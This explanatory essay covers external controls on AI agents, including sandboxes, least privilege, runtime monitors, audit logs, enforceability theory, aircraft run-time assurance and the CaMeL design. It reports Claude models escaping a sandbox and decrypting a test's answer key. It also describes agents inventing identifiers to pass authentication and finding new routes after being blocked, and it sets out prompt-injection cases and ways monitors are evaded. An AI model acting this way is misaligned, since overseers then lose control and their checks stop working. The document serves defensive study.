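# Architecture, monitoring and audit logging as means of controlling deployed AI systems

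## Three ways to control an AI system from outside the model

An organisation that deploys an AI model can try to make the model behave well, or it can build controls around the model that do not depend on its good behaviour. The first approach aims to improve alignment, the degree to which a model pursues what its developers and users intend. The second takes three main forms. Architecture is how a system's parts are arranged, especially what each part may do and which checkpoints its actions must pass. Runtime monitoring is inspecting a system's behaviour as it runs, using ordinary software or another model. Audit logging is keeping records from which someone can later reconstruct and check what happened. Most of the ideas behind these controls date from the early 1970s, when security researchers had to protect computers that many people shared. They matter more now because AI models run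 commands, send messages and move money.

None of these controls changes the model. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) acknowledges this limit for one such design, which governs an agent's actions but not the model's behaviour.

In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 policy and standards documents, and found that many of them blur the boundary between a model and a system. They propose that a model consists of trained parameters and their architecture (here meaning the layout of the neural network), while a system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Below, "AI system" also includes the permissions, data and people around the model. The distinction can determine who is held responsible for harm.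 Sun and colleagues cite a Chinese court that convicted the developers of the app AlienChat over obscene output. The court faulted the developers rather than the underlying model because components outside the model had elicited the material. In its guidance on the EU's AI Act, the European Commission also treats a model as one component of a system, and says that an AI agent will typically count as a system.

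### One cycle of an agent

An agent is an AI system in which a model chooses actions over many steps. For example, a shop's agent reads customers' emails and may issue refunds of up to 200 euros. A customer writes that a 60-euro kettle arrived broken. The agent then follows the same cycle that the OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin (2026) describes for his company's programming agent in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*.

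Software around the model first assembles the input from the shop's instructions, a list of the tools the model may request (look up an order, issue a refund, send a reply) and the customer's email. The model then generates text, usually starting with a chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts or answers. Here it might write that the order number matches and the return period is still open. Next it writes a tool call, a request for the software to carry out an action, in this case a refund of 60 euros on that order. The model cannot make the payment itself, so the software reads the request, contacts the payment service and adds the result, such as "refund accepted", to the input. The model runs again on the longer input, and the cycle repeats until it writes a message without a tool call. According to Bolin, an agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it reaches that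 point.

So everything the agent does to the world passes through ordinary software, and that is where outside controls can take hold.

Architecture determines in advance which actions the system can take. The shop can build the refund tool so that it refunds only the card used for the order and rejects any amount above 200 euros. The tool would then reject a refund of 5,000 euros even if the model requested it. The shop can also leave out any tool for changing prices.

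A monitor acts during the cycle or soon after it. A blocking monitor can stop an action before it takes effect. It compares the requested 60 euros with the email and holds the payment if the two do not match. An offline monitor reviews behaviour after the action has taken effect. It might go through the day's transcripts at night (a transcript is the stored record of one model run, with its inputs, reasoning text, tool calls and results). By then the money has gone, but the shop can still suspend the agent before the next morning's emails.

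An audit log is used last, perhaps weeks later, when an accountant asks why one customer received three refunds. Its value depends on what the shop stored. An order number and an amount are enough to prove that a payment took place, but the accountant also needs the email and the rest of the transcript to find out why.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), the security researchers Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of relying on records alone. They compared the approach to putting a strong padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can get at the papers but will damage the cabinet, so the owner will learn of the loss. They warned that a break-in to a computer usually leaves no such damage, and that a clever attacker can also undo the stored traces. Tamper-evident logs address this problem by letting a reader detect later alteration or deletion.

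### The reference monitor, least privilege and sandboxes

The strictest idea of a checkpoint comes from a study for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it had to assume that one of them might write programs to reach other people's secrets. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, described a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what it may do. The mechanism has to meet three conditions:

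- Nobody can tamper with it.
- Every access goes through it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson gave a reason for each condition. A check that an attacker can alter gives no protection. Any program that may skip the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same conditions. If people cannot establish that the check works in all cases, they have no basis for certifying the system.

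Anderson then assessed a commercial machine of the time, the HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III, against these conditions. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write files, the program called the operating system, which mostly ran with that confinement switched off, so some accesses escaped the check. Even if the operating system is counted as the checkpoint, its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse completely, and testers had broken into it repeatedly.

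The check on the refund agent can pass or fail in the same ways. A few lines of code that compare an amount with 200 are small enough to verify. They give no protection if the agent can edit them, or if it can run commands on a machine that stores the payment password and so pay without calling the refund tool. *Kairos* (2026), a recent design for agent security, addresses this second weakness by placing its monitor lower down, where data enters and leaves the machine. *Kairos* points out that a monitor placed where the software dispatches tool calls sees only the actions that an agent declares. In *Tether* (2026), which deals with agents that type commands into a terminal, the monitor holds back file changes and network requests and releases them only if the policy permits everything the agent has done so far. *Tether* also observes that many agents in commercial use rely on a second language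 model to review commands before they run. Such a reviewer is a blocking monitor, and it may be well protected and see every command, but it is not a reference monitor in Anderson's sense because nobody can test it on every input it could receive.

Least privilege means giving each component only the permissions its task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder explained that this limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a permission. They also advised designers to list what is allowed and refuse everything else. If that list is missing an entry, legitimate work is blocked and people notice quickly, whereas a gap in a list of prohibitions can go unnoticed. Under least privilege, the refund agent can use order records and one narrow payment function, but not payroll or the shop's bank login.

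A sandbox applies the same thinking to running programs. It is an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program's actions from affecting anything outside. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes two barriers around Claude Code, the AI company's programming agent. One stops the agent from modifying files outside its working folder. The other sends all internet traffic through a separate program that restricts which sites the agent can reach. The network barrier matters because an agent behind the file barrier alone could still send out whatever it can read. Keeping valuable things out of the sandbox is safer still. In May, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's observation that credentials that never enter a sandbox cannot leak from it, whatever the cause.

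A sandbox may not cover every tool an agent uses, and the gaps are easy to miss. In the OpenAI agent that Bolin describes, the sandbox covers the built-in tool for running commands, but not tools that users connect from other providers, which have to enforce their own limits.

### Where the harm comes from

A wrong refund can have different causes. The agent may make an honest mistake, such as confusing two customers with the same surname. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar mistake from the company's internal incident log. A user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and it tried to delete the job with the most similar name on a shared cluster, though that job could have belonged to someone else.

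Outsiders can also cause the harm on purpose. Prompt injection is text in data the model reads that is meant to make the model follow someone else's instructions. A fraudster could add a line to an email stating that shop policy now grants every complainant 200 euros. The weakness is hard to remove because the shop's instructions and the customer's words both reach the model as text. In August, Willison (2026) distinguished this danger from accidental damage and said it worried him more. A fraudster can keep rewriting the email until it works, whereas no one is trying to make accidental mistakes more frequent.

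Finally, the model may pursue something its operators did not intend. In mild cases it is overeager. It understands the task and tries to help, but goes further than anyone authorised, for instance by using a password it found. In extreme cases it pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in March 2026, before the year's later incidents, that it did not see the extreme form in practice. In May it reported that Claude models had escaped a sandbox to complete a task and had decrypted the answer key of a test they were taking. Both incidents look more like overeagerness than pursuit of a separate goal.

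An outside control can often work regardless of whether an agent is confused, deceived or disobedient. The 200-euro cap, for example, holds in all three cases. The cause matters more when someone is deciding how far to trust a monitor.

### Guarantees and measured rates

A guarantee is a claim that holds for every run under stated assumptions. For the shop, it might be that no single refund exceeds 200 euros, provided that every payment goes through the check, the check is correct and nobody has altered it. No email can change this, but the shop can still lose money if an assumption is false or the rule is inadequate. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a partly verified monitor for agents' tool calls, describes both problems. A corrupted address directory can supply a wrong address even when the monitor follows its rule, and the monitor cannot enforce a rule that is missing from its policy.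 For example, a cap on each refund does not prevent fifty refunds of 199 euros. Even if the shop listed every rule it wanted, some might be unenforceable, because a monitor can enforce only certain kinds of rule.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports several measured failure rates for a monitor model that reviews an agent's actions and can block them. In one experiment, 1,053 paid testers were each shown a clearly dangerous command among the requests they had to approve or refuse. They refused it 13.6 percent of the time, while the monitor blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers also grew less careful, and their refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after fifty or more requests. This is strong evidence against relying on a tired person's approval, but the monitor still let through 11 percent of the dangerous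 commands in this test.

In an earlier evaluation of the same product by Anthropic, the monitor missed 17 percent of 52 real overeager actions, mostly because it identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic reports that none of 720 attempts succeeded in a later prompt injection test. If those attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4 percent, at 95 percent confidence. But the testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and counting only the scenarios raises that bound to about 4 percent. They had also tuned the attacks against an older model, so the result is weak evidence about attacks tuned against the current one. Anthropic writes that the monitor "does not eliminate risk" and recommends human review for high-stakes changes. Anderson concluded in 1972 that when a team hired to break into a computer system fails,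 the system's security is still unknown.

A monitor that stops most attacks can still fail against someone who keeps trying. Suppose the shop's monitor stops 89 percent of fraudulent refunds and a fraudster sends twenty emails. If the monitor's errors are independent, the chance that at least one email succeeds is 1 − 0.89²⁰, or about 90 percent. With the cap in place, the fraudster gains 440 euros on average; without it, the loss depends on how much each email asks for. The monitor makes losses less frequent, while the cap limits their size. The monitor can also attempt judgments that no short rule captures, such as whether a complaint is plausible.

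People disagree over whether controls outside the model can replace alignment. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) call aligning opaque models intractable and would put the effort into checking them from outside. Those who doubt that this is enough can point to Anthropic's observation that more capable models often get around restrictions "nobody thought to write down".

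## What a monitor can enforce, in theory and on a taxiing aircraft

Fred Schneider proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that some rules cannot be enforced by any mechanism that follows a program step by step and halts it before a step that would break a rule. Reference monitors and firewalls are mechanisms of this kind. A blocking monitor around an AI agent usually refuses one action and lets the agent continue, instead of halting it. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, extended Schneider's result to agents that use tools and found that this difference does not allow the monitor to enforce any new kind of rule.

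### Runs and bad beginnings

Schneider describes a program by its runs, which are finite or infinite sequences of events. In one run of the refund agent, an email arrives, and the agent looks up the order, refunds 60 euros and sends a reply. A policy is a condition that separates acceptable runs from unacceptable ones.

At any moment the monitor has a record of the events so far, but no information about later events or about what the agent would have done with a different email. Schneider derives three constraints from this. Let p(σ) be the monitor's verdict on a run σ, true if the run is acceptable.

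1. The monitor must judge each run on its own. If Π is the set of all runs the program can produce, the program satisfies the policy exactly when p(σ) is true for every σ in Π. A condition that compares runs with one another does not have this form.
2. A bad beginning must stay bad. If p(τ) is false for a finite run τ, then p must also be false for every run that starts with τ. The program could stop immediately after τ, so the monitor cannot let τ pass in the hope that later events will repair it.
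3. The monitor must be able to reject a bad run after finitely many steps. If p(σ) is false, then p is already false for the first i events of σ, for some number i. Otherwise the monitor would never have a moment at which to act.

Policies that meet all three constraints are safety properties. Each has a set of bad beginnings, and a run breaks the policy exactly when it starts with one of them. Schneider proved that no halting monitor can enforce any other kind of policy.

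Suppose the shop wants a bookkeeping entry for every refund, and the agent pays first and writes the entry afterwards. Until then the books are wrong, and the run might end there if the machine crashes. Under the second constraint, a halting monitor would have to refuse the refund, even though the entry would nearly always have followed. The shop can avoid the problem by requiring the entry first, because "no refund without an earlier entry" is a safety property.

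The theorem sets an upper limit on what a monitor can enforce, and a real monitor reaches it only if, as Anderson required, nobody can tamper with it and it observes every relevant event. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some deep in the system, and that a rule about sending has to cover them all. Similarly, a rule that mentions only the refund tool would not stop the refund agent from giving money away through vouchers, price corrections or a second kettle.

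If the shop runs several monitors at once, together they enforce all their policies. A monitor can also enforce a stricter rule than the shop needs, but it can then block runs that comply with the shop's policy, and in the extreme case it blocks everything. Ray therefore adds a second requirement, that the monitor must never alter a compliant run.

### Three rules for the refund agent

The rule "no refund above 200 euros without approval" is a safety property. A run breaks it at the moment of a large refund with no approval before it. Schneider writes such rules as security automata, which consist of states and of arrows for the events that may happen in each state. The monitor updates the state after each event, and if the agent attempts an event for which there is no arrow, the monitor stops it. For a single order, the automaton needs two states:

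```
                      approval
  +-------------+ -----------------> +----------+
  | NO APPROVAL |                    | APPROVED |
  |   (start)   | <----------------- |          |
  +-------------+  refund above 200  +----------+
```

Smaller refunds and all other events leave the state unchanged. The left-hand box has no arrow for a refund above 200 euros, so the monitor blocks such a refund there. In the right-hand box, the refund goes through and uses up the approval. The approval has to come from an employee through a channel that the agent cannot write to. Otherwise the agent could approve its own refunds, and the shop would lose the money even though the automaton works as designed.

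Rules can also depend on running totals. One of Ray's examples is a cap on the total that an assistant may transfer to any one recipient in a day. Enforcing it requires a counter for each recipient and a clock that the agent cannot change. Such a cap would prevent a shop's agent from giving the same customer fifty refunds of 199 euros in one day.

The rule "every valid claim is eventually paid" is instead a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens. However long a customer has waited, the agent could still pay tomorrow, so the monitor can never establish a violation. Halting the agent would only ensure that the customer is never paid. Schneider gives a similar example of a seller who has taken a payment. An automaton that blocks every action except delivery still cannot make the seller deliver.

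If the shop has to pay within 14 days, a violation has a definite date and the rule becomes a safety property. The monitor still cannot enforce it, because the deadline passes even if the agent is halted. Schneider uses a time limit of this kind to show that some safety properties are unenforceable too. A monitor can, however, enforce a limit counted in the agent's own steps. For example, it can forbid the agent to open an eleventh new claim while an older valid one is waiting. This keeps the agent from neglecting old claims in favour of new ones, but does not ensure that any claim is paid.

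"Refund only honest customers" is unenforceable for another reason. An honest customer and a liar can send the same email about the same kind of kettle, with the same photograph. Their records are then identical, so the monitor has no basis for treating them differently. Suppose 100 claims look alike in the record and five are fraudulent. A monitor that blocks each claim with probability q stops 5q fraudulent payments on average but also turns away 95q honest customers, so raising q to stop more fraud means refusing more honest claims.

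Ray proves a general version of this trade-off, in which the available information and the rate of missed violations set a minimum rate of wrongful blocks. Better information can lower that minimum. For instance, the shop could pay only after the warehouse has scanned the returned kettle. A monitor can enforce this rule because it concerns recorded events, but it differs from the original rule, since a fraudster can send back somebody else's broken kettle.

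### Editing, secrecy and events beyond control

Schneider's monitor can only stop a run. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied monitors they called edit automata, which can also change a run. An edit automaton can suppress an action the program attempts or insert one it did not attempt. This lets it enforce some policies that are not safety properties, such as the bookkeeping rule in its original order. The monitor holds the refund back until the agent has written the entry, then releases both. *Tether*, the terminal monitor described earlier, similarly withholds file changes until it has checked them.

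The technique works only if the monitor can delay actions. Ray points out that a payment cannot be recalled once made, so a monitor that must allow or refuse each payment immediately cannot enforce a rule about what must follow it. Holding the payment back also fails if the agent waits for the message "refund accepted" before it writes the entry, because then neither step ever happens. A monitor that uses insertion to pay neglected claims needs some way to tell which claims are valid, which means taking over the agent's job.

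Secrecy is harder still, because it is a property of sets of runs rather than of single runs. Suppose the shop keeps a confidential list of suspected fraudsters, and the agent replies to one customer, "We will look into your claim within three days." That run alone does not reveal who is on the list. But if the agent sends this reply only to people on the list, the reply reveals that they are on it. To find the leak, someone has to compare runs that differ only in whether the customer is listed. Schneider's definition of a policy allows conditions on the whole set of a program's runs, but a monitor that judges one run at a time cannot check them. Clarkson and Schneider later named such conditions hyperproperties. David Basin's lecture slides *Enforceable Security Policies*, whose title is borrowed from Schneider, make the same distinction between properties of behaviours and properties of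 sets of behaviours.

A monitor can even cause a leak. If it blocks replies only to listed customers, a customer who gets no reply can infer that they are on the list. In practice, monitors protect secrets by enforcing a stricter safety property. Schneider's example of a security automaton forbids a program to send any message after it has read a file. Under that rule, the refund agent could send no replies after reading the list, not even harmless ones. Designs that track where data came from, such as CaMeL, can be more selective about what they block.

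*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin et al., 2012) separates the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. The advancing calendar in the deadline example belongs to the second group, as does a bank opening a dispute over a customer's order. A shop's monitor can react to the dispute by blocking further refunds on the order, so it can enforce "no refund during a dispute". It cannot enforce "no dispute after a refund", because it cannot stop the bank from opening one. An offline monitor can only observe the agent's actions and cannot prevent any of them.

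### A neural network on the runway

Monitors work best when the rule is a boundary that instruments can measure and when engineers have prepared a safe response. The Simplex design, which Lui Sha described in 2001, depends on both conditions. It lets a capable but unverified controller run the system under the supervision of a simpler, verified one. *GURU* (2026) summarises the design as a decision module that switches to a verified fallback whenever the system approaches the edge of its safe region. In aerospace, this approach is called run-time assurance.

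The aviation software standard DO-178C requires evidence that a program does what its requirements state and nothing else. Engineers normally provide this evidence by tracing the code back to those requirements. Cofer (2020), an engineer at Collins Aerospace, observes in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* that nothing in a neural network's source code can be traced in this way. The paper proposes guaranteeing the behaviour of the whole system instead, using an architecture around the network that keeps any unexpected behaviour by the network from affecting safety.

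The test case was an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway, using a neural network to estimate its position from camera images. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) searched automatically generated runway scenarios for failures and found conditions in which the aircraft, operating without a monitor, left the runway. They used these results to retrain the network, which can remove failures that testers have discovered. Cofer's team wanted protection against the failures that testers miss.

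Their safe region depends mainly on the cross-track error. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024), which uses the same kind of taxiing system as its example, defines this as the horizontal distance between the runway's centre line and the aircraft's long axis. The requirement that the aircraft not run off the side of the runway is a safety property in Schneider's sense, because a violation happens at a definite moment and nothing later can undo it.

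Cofer's architecture estimates the cross-track error in three ways that do not rely on the neural network:

| Monitor | How it estimates the error | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up velocity readings from the satellite signal | By preference |
| Computer vision | Finds the centre line with conventional edge and pattern detection | When GPS is missing or less accurate; also corrects the GPS position |
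| Inertial | Adds up acceleration readings, starting from the best earlier estimate | When both of the others are missing |

A selector continually picks the estimate with the highest confidence. Varying how the estimates are produced helps because identical copies of a program share the same faults. *GURU* notes that the nuclear industry, too, relies on diverse designs to guard against such faults.

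Another monitor checks whether the current camera image resembles the network's training data. Cofer limits it to helping the system return to normal after an intervention. This caution is sensible because, according to *GURU*, a model's estimates of its own uncertainty become less reliable when the data shift away from what it was trained on, which is when an independent check matters most.

The fallback has two levels. SLOW reduces the aircraft's speed, and HALT stops it. The system bases these commands on the aircraft's current position and on where it would come to rest if it braked now, because a moving aircraft cannot stop at once. In Basin's terms, the monitor can observe the last metres of rolling but cannot prevent them, so it has to act while a stop inside the safe region is still possible. Slowing down makes this easier. With constant braking, the stopping distance grows with the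 square of the speed, so halving the speed cuts the distance to a quarter. SLOW also gives the network time to correct its estimate, which avoids needless stops on the runway.

To test the design, the team deliberately trained the network badly. One version learned only from morning images and then had to steer at four in the afternoon, and another learned only from afternoon images and had to steer at noon. In both cases the monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe. The team's paper, *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020), concludes that the architecture can maintain safety despite defects in the network. The evidence is a demonstration with a defect that Collins Aerospace itself describes as simulated. Cofer presents recordings from before and after the monitors were in place but doesn't give the number of runs, so a failure rate can't be calculated.

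The stronger claim is that the logic provably meets its formal specifications. The team generated the selector and the component that issues SLOW and HALT from those specifications, along with the proofs. The proofs hold only if their assumptions do. The system uses braking profiles, a runway database and camera calibration, and an error in any of these could put the aircraft on the grass even if every component works as specified.

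Cofer's team then worked on collision avoidance in flight. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so that design needs a conventional avoidance function as its fallback. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites the group's 2022 paper on a flight test of a collision avoidance network with run-time assurance.

### What aviation regulators have done since

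Cofer's design was based on an ASTM standard whose 2017 edition covered only unmanned aircraft. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), applies to aircraft systems more generally, and its full title includes run-time assurance.

Regulators have been slower to settle on general rules. In its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stated that the industry "lacks a method for the safety assurance of AI". The FAA chose to start with low-risk uses and develop its methods from experience. It treats networks that stay fixed after training separately from those that keep learning in operation. It has since sponsored research, including *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (July 2026), a study of how to assure, at the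 highest level of criticality, an AI system that aligns an aircraft with the runway. The study carries a notice that it is not FAA policy.

EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has drafted more of its rules in advance. It told a conference in September that it had proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and a new edition of its technical guidance in June 2026 (EASA, 2026). Both were still proposals. One of EASA's principles follows the same logic as Simplex. An AI tool may not need formal approval if something independent fully verifies its output, but it does if people rely on the output unchecked.

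The industry's own standard for developing machine-learning components is also unfinished. The *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of EUROCAE, the European body that writes standards for aviation equipment, lists it as under development, and *GURU* still described it that way in November 2026.

### From the runway to the office

The taxiing aircraft had a safe region that instruments could measure, sensors the neural network could not influence, and a safe fallback. An office agent has each of these to some degree, depending on its task.

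The amount, the recipient and the number of payments in a day are parts of the refund agent's safe region that are as easy to measure as a distance from a line. Checking such facts can also improve an agent's work. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) placed short Python checks between an agent and its tools to compare each request with the state of a database. On the benchmark it used, the checks could raise the share of tasks the agent completed, because they stopped silent errors that the agent could not have recovered from.

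But much office work has no such boundary. No instrument measures whether a complaint is plausible or a reply is fair. Cofer raised a version of this problem for aircraft, asking whether engineers can always define monitors and fallbacks that are simpler to verify than the network they guard. Bloomfield and Rushby, who want runtime checks around AI components, concede that correctness is hard to specify and check in general computer work.

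In an office, the payment service's ledger, the warehouse scanner and the clock can also be trusted sensors, as long as the agent can read them but not write to them. The customer's email does not qualify, because a fraudster can choose every word of it. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) examined monitors that apply rules over many steps. Richer rules, which account for timing and how events relate, could separate harmful runs from harmless ones more precisely, but they also depended on parts of the record that an attacker can write to.

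A refund agent is easy to give a safe fallback. The monitor can hold the payment and pass the claim to an employee, which only delays the refund. The shop can build an equivalent of SLOW by temporarily lowering the cap. Other agents, like an aircraft in flight, cannot safely stop at any moment. If a monitor halts an agent halfway through moving a customer database, the records may be split between the old system and the new, with neither working. For such a task, someone has to build the safe state beforehand, for instance by keeping a backup that the agent cannot reach.

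When a monitor refuses an office agent's action, the language model receives the refusal as new text and may try something else, whereas HALT gave the taxi network no other route to try. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes models making up user identifiers to get past an authentication check, and finding other unsafe routes after a monitor had blocked the direct one. The survey rates runtime monitors as the best available combination of practicality and demonstrated benefit, but finds that their guarantees cover only one step or a few. Ray concludes that error rates measured on recordings of an unmonitored agent may not hold for a monitored one, because a block changes what the agent does next. The shop therefore has to test its monitor in place, with the agent free to react to each refusal.

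## CaMeL, an agent design that limits what untrusted text can do

An agent that is refused one action can try another route because its model keeps choosing actions after reading what the tools return. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind in which one model instead writes a complete plan before the system opens any file, email or web page that an outsider might have written. A prompt injection in that material can't choose the agent's actions because the plan is already fixed.

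CaMeL's protection does not depend on any model recognising an attack. Developers can also train models to resist planted instructions or add a second model to detect them, but both methods sometimes fail. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, calls 99 percent detection a failing grade in security, because attackers keep trying.

### Two models and an interpreter

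CaMeL builds on a design that Willison proposed in 2023, in which a privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. When the quarantined model summarises an email, for example, the privileged model receives only a name for the summary. It can have the summary displayed to the user without reading it.

Debenedetti and colleagues found a weakness in this arrangement. If the user wants to send something to an address in a file, the quarantined model has to extract the address. Text planted in the file can make it return a different one, so that the privileged model orders the requested action with the wrong address.

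CaMeL closes the gap with an interpreter, which is ordinary software. The privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, and the interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. It also attaches labels, called capabilities, to every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that the labels record a value's sources (where it came from) and its readers (who may see it). The interpreter tracks which values the program derived from which others, so an address extracted from an untrusted email also counts as untrusted.

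Before each tool call, the interpreter runs the policy for that tool. A policy is a short Python function that takes the arguments and their labels and returns "allowed" or "denied" with a reason. One policy that Nikolaou and colleagues reproduce allows a password change only if the new password comes from a trusted source. Using labels and policies this way is a form of information-flow control, an older security technique that tracks data through a program and restricts where it may go.

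The division of work can also protect privacy. The quarantined model's task is easier, so a small model on the user's own machine may be able to do it. The company that runs the privileged model would then never see the user's files.

### Sending Bob a document

The paper's own example, which Willison reproduces, is a request to send Bob the document he asked for at the last meeting. The meeting notes contain both the name of the document and Bob's email address. The privileged model sees only this request and descriptions of the available tools. In simplified form, it might write:

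```
1  notes   = find_notes("last meeting")
2  address = ask_quarantined("Bob's email address", notes)
3  title   = ask_quarantined("document Bob asked for", notes)
4  doc     = fetch_document(title)
5  send_document(doc, recipient=address)
```

Suppose that someone has added a sentence to the notes telling any assistant to send the payroll file to an outside address. The user works in finance and may open that file. In the worst case, the quarantined model does everything the planted sentence demands:

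| Line | What the interpreter does | What the planted sentence achieves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fetches the notes and labels them as coming from a file that others can edit | Nothing, because the program is complete and the privileged model never sees the notes |
| 2 | Stores the quarantined model's answer, which inherits the label | The answer is the outside address |
| 3 | Does the same for the title | The answer is the name of the payroll file |
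| 4 | Fetches the document and labels it with its permitted readers, the finance staff | The wrong document is now inside the system |
| 5 | Compares the recipient with the document's readers | The policy denies the call |

At line 1, the sentence loses the ability to add actions, and at line 5 it loses the ability to misdirect the payroll file. Both protections are necessary. Without the policy, the agent would have sent the payroll file outside the company while following its program exactly.

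If the notes contain no planted text, line 5 succeeds as long as Bob is already a permitted reader of the document. If he is not, the system has to refuse or ask the user, because Bob's real address and a planted one would come from the same file and carry the same label. The policy also allows line 5 to run if the planted sentence swaps in a different document that Bob may read.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

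Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, give an exact definition of what CaMeL provides. It has two parts:

1. Control-flow integrity: the agent makes only tool calls that its program provides for, and the program depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions.
2. Policy enforcement: every tool call satisfies the security policy, given its arguments and their labels.

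Both parts hold for any text the tools return, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Untrusted data can still influence which branch of the program runs. If the program contains "if the notes mention a deadline, send a reminder", anyone who can edit the notes can trigger the reminder, but they cannot add another action to the program.

The guarantee assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, which is not the case if the user pastes in text from an attacker's website. It also assumes that the labels are correct, that the policy forbids what the owner wants to forbid, and that the interpreter works as described. With an empty policy, only control-flow integrity remains, and the agent would send the payroll file.

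The interpreter does not fully meet its assumption. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) models CaMeL in a formal language and proves noninterference for that language, which means, roughly, that changing the protected inputs does not change what an observer can see. Noninterference is a property of several runs compared with each other, so an ordinary monitor cannot check it. Labels serve as a cautious substitute within a single run. According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, the same work found that CaMeL's labels can miss an influence that passes through a condition. Suppose a program addresses a message to the accounts department, then changes the recipient to the manager if the notes mention a complaint. If the notes don't mention one, the second instruction never runs, and the recipient can keep its trusted label even though the notes decided who gets the message.

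Information can also leak through behaviour that the labels do not cover. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, list running time, error messages and the number of times a loop repeats. *The LLMbda Calculus* identifies a related leak in CaMeL's retries after a failure, since a failure caused by a policy reveals something about the data.

### Results on AgentDojo

The AgentDojo benchmark tests agents in simulated office, banking, chat and travel accounts. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker goals. The version Peters-Gill and colleagues used combines these into 949 attack cases. After each test, software inspects the accounts to see whether the agent completed its task and whether the attack succeeded.

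*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) reports that, in the latest version of the CaMeL paper, the design solves 77 percent of the tasks with its guarantee in force, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent. Tallam and Miller gave a figure of 67 percent for CaMeL in July 2025. On the median task, CaMeL uses 2.82 times as many input tokens (the word fragments by which providers charge) and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

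The loss can be much larger with a weaker model. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, list CaMeL's published results with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, beside their own test of an undefended agent. CaMeL completed 53.6 percent of ordinary tasks, compared with 83.0 percent for the undefended agent. No attacks on CaMeL succeeded, while 57.7 percent of those on the undefended agent did.

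Two later groups ran the released code. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing design, reports that none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, against 59 for SecureClaw. Nikolaou and colleagues tested CaMeL without any attacks, using a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL completed 49 of 97 tasks. In 22 others the program ran but did not do what the user wanted, and in most of the remaining 26 the policies stopped it.

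The zeros for successful attacks are weaker evidence of security than they appear. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also reached zero with GPT-4o by having a second model clean each tool's output, which guarantees nothing. Their agent still completed 74.1 percent of ordinary tasks, and they conclude that the benchmark's attacks are too weak. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks with no added defence. They warn against reading this as immunity, because attackers who could adapt their methods in a large public competition succeeded against every frontier model tested. The case for CaMeL therefore rests mainly on its guarantee, and AgentDojo is more useful for measuring how much that guarantee reduces task completion.

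### False content, policies and approvals

CaMeL does not ensure that the content of a message is true. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that emails the day's schedule to the user's boss. Under a design like CaMeL, text planted in the calendar cannot change the recipient, but it can rewrite the email. Debenedetti, who co-wrote the CaMeL paper, also co-wrote *Design Patterns*, which acknowledges this limit. Tallam and Miller object that CaMeL also leaves the agent's answer to its own user unchecked, so a summary of a planted document could pass on a false instruction. They propose auditing every answer with another model, but protection would then depend again on a model with a measured failure rate. In a passage Willison quotes, the CaMeL paper promises only guarantees "against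 unintended actions and data exfiltration".

A plausible policy can still fail. Singh and Srinivasa tested a coding agent that had to upload a status report to an approved service. Their system was simpler than CaMeL, and its rule checked only each request's destination. When planted text instructed the agent to include a secret in the upload, the rule allowed it because the destination was approved. Cutting off the network stopped the leaks but also blocked legitimate uploads, and the agent then completed only 12 of 24 ordinary runs in the larger test. A filter that searched each upload for complete lines of the secret file allowed all the legitimate work, but two attacks evaded it by sending the secret value without the rest of its line.

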